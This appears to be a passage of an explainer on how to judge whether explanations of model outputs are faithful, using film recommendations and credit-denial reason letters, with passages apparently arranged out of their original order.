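The first explanation is best if its values should predict the effect of the user deleting one film. The second is best if the cited films should be enough to support the recommendation by themselves. The third is best if the recommendation should collapse without the cited films, although C and D have the smallest effects when deleted one at a time. More data would not settle which explanation is the most faithful, because each criterion defines faithfulness differently.

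Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. A faithful explanation must describe the model's behaviour accurately, but "because you watched C and D" doesn't specify which behaviour it describes. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the explanation means, which changes to the input would test it, and how to combine the results. The researchers rewrote eight existing criteria in terms of these choices and found that the criteria differed on them.

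An explanation's purpose can help determine how to credit factors that act together. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must state its principal reasons. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A method that divides joint effects equally gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a letter with room for two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4. If the lender's record of credit use was wrong, an applicant reading the letter would have no reason to check that record.

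Deletion is not the right test for every letter. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so a test that deletes one factor at a time would miss both.

If several criteria are acceptable, a company could try them all and publish the one its explanations pass. Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to report and justify their choices, which would at least let others object. Making those choices before seeing any results would be safer still.

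Suppose a film service explains a recommendation with "because you watched A and B". An evaluator might take this to mean that the recommended film would leave the top ten if the user deleted both. To test this, the evaluator would delete A and B from the history without retraining the model, then compare the result with deleting random pairs. The evaluator would also have to choose between an average and a pass rate. If deleting the cited films lowers the recommended film's score by 0.30 for half of the users and by nothing for the rest, the average drop is 0.15, the same as if the score had fallen by 0.15 for everyone, even though half of the users got a reason that had no effect on their recommendation.
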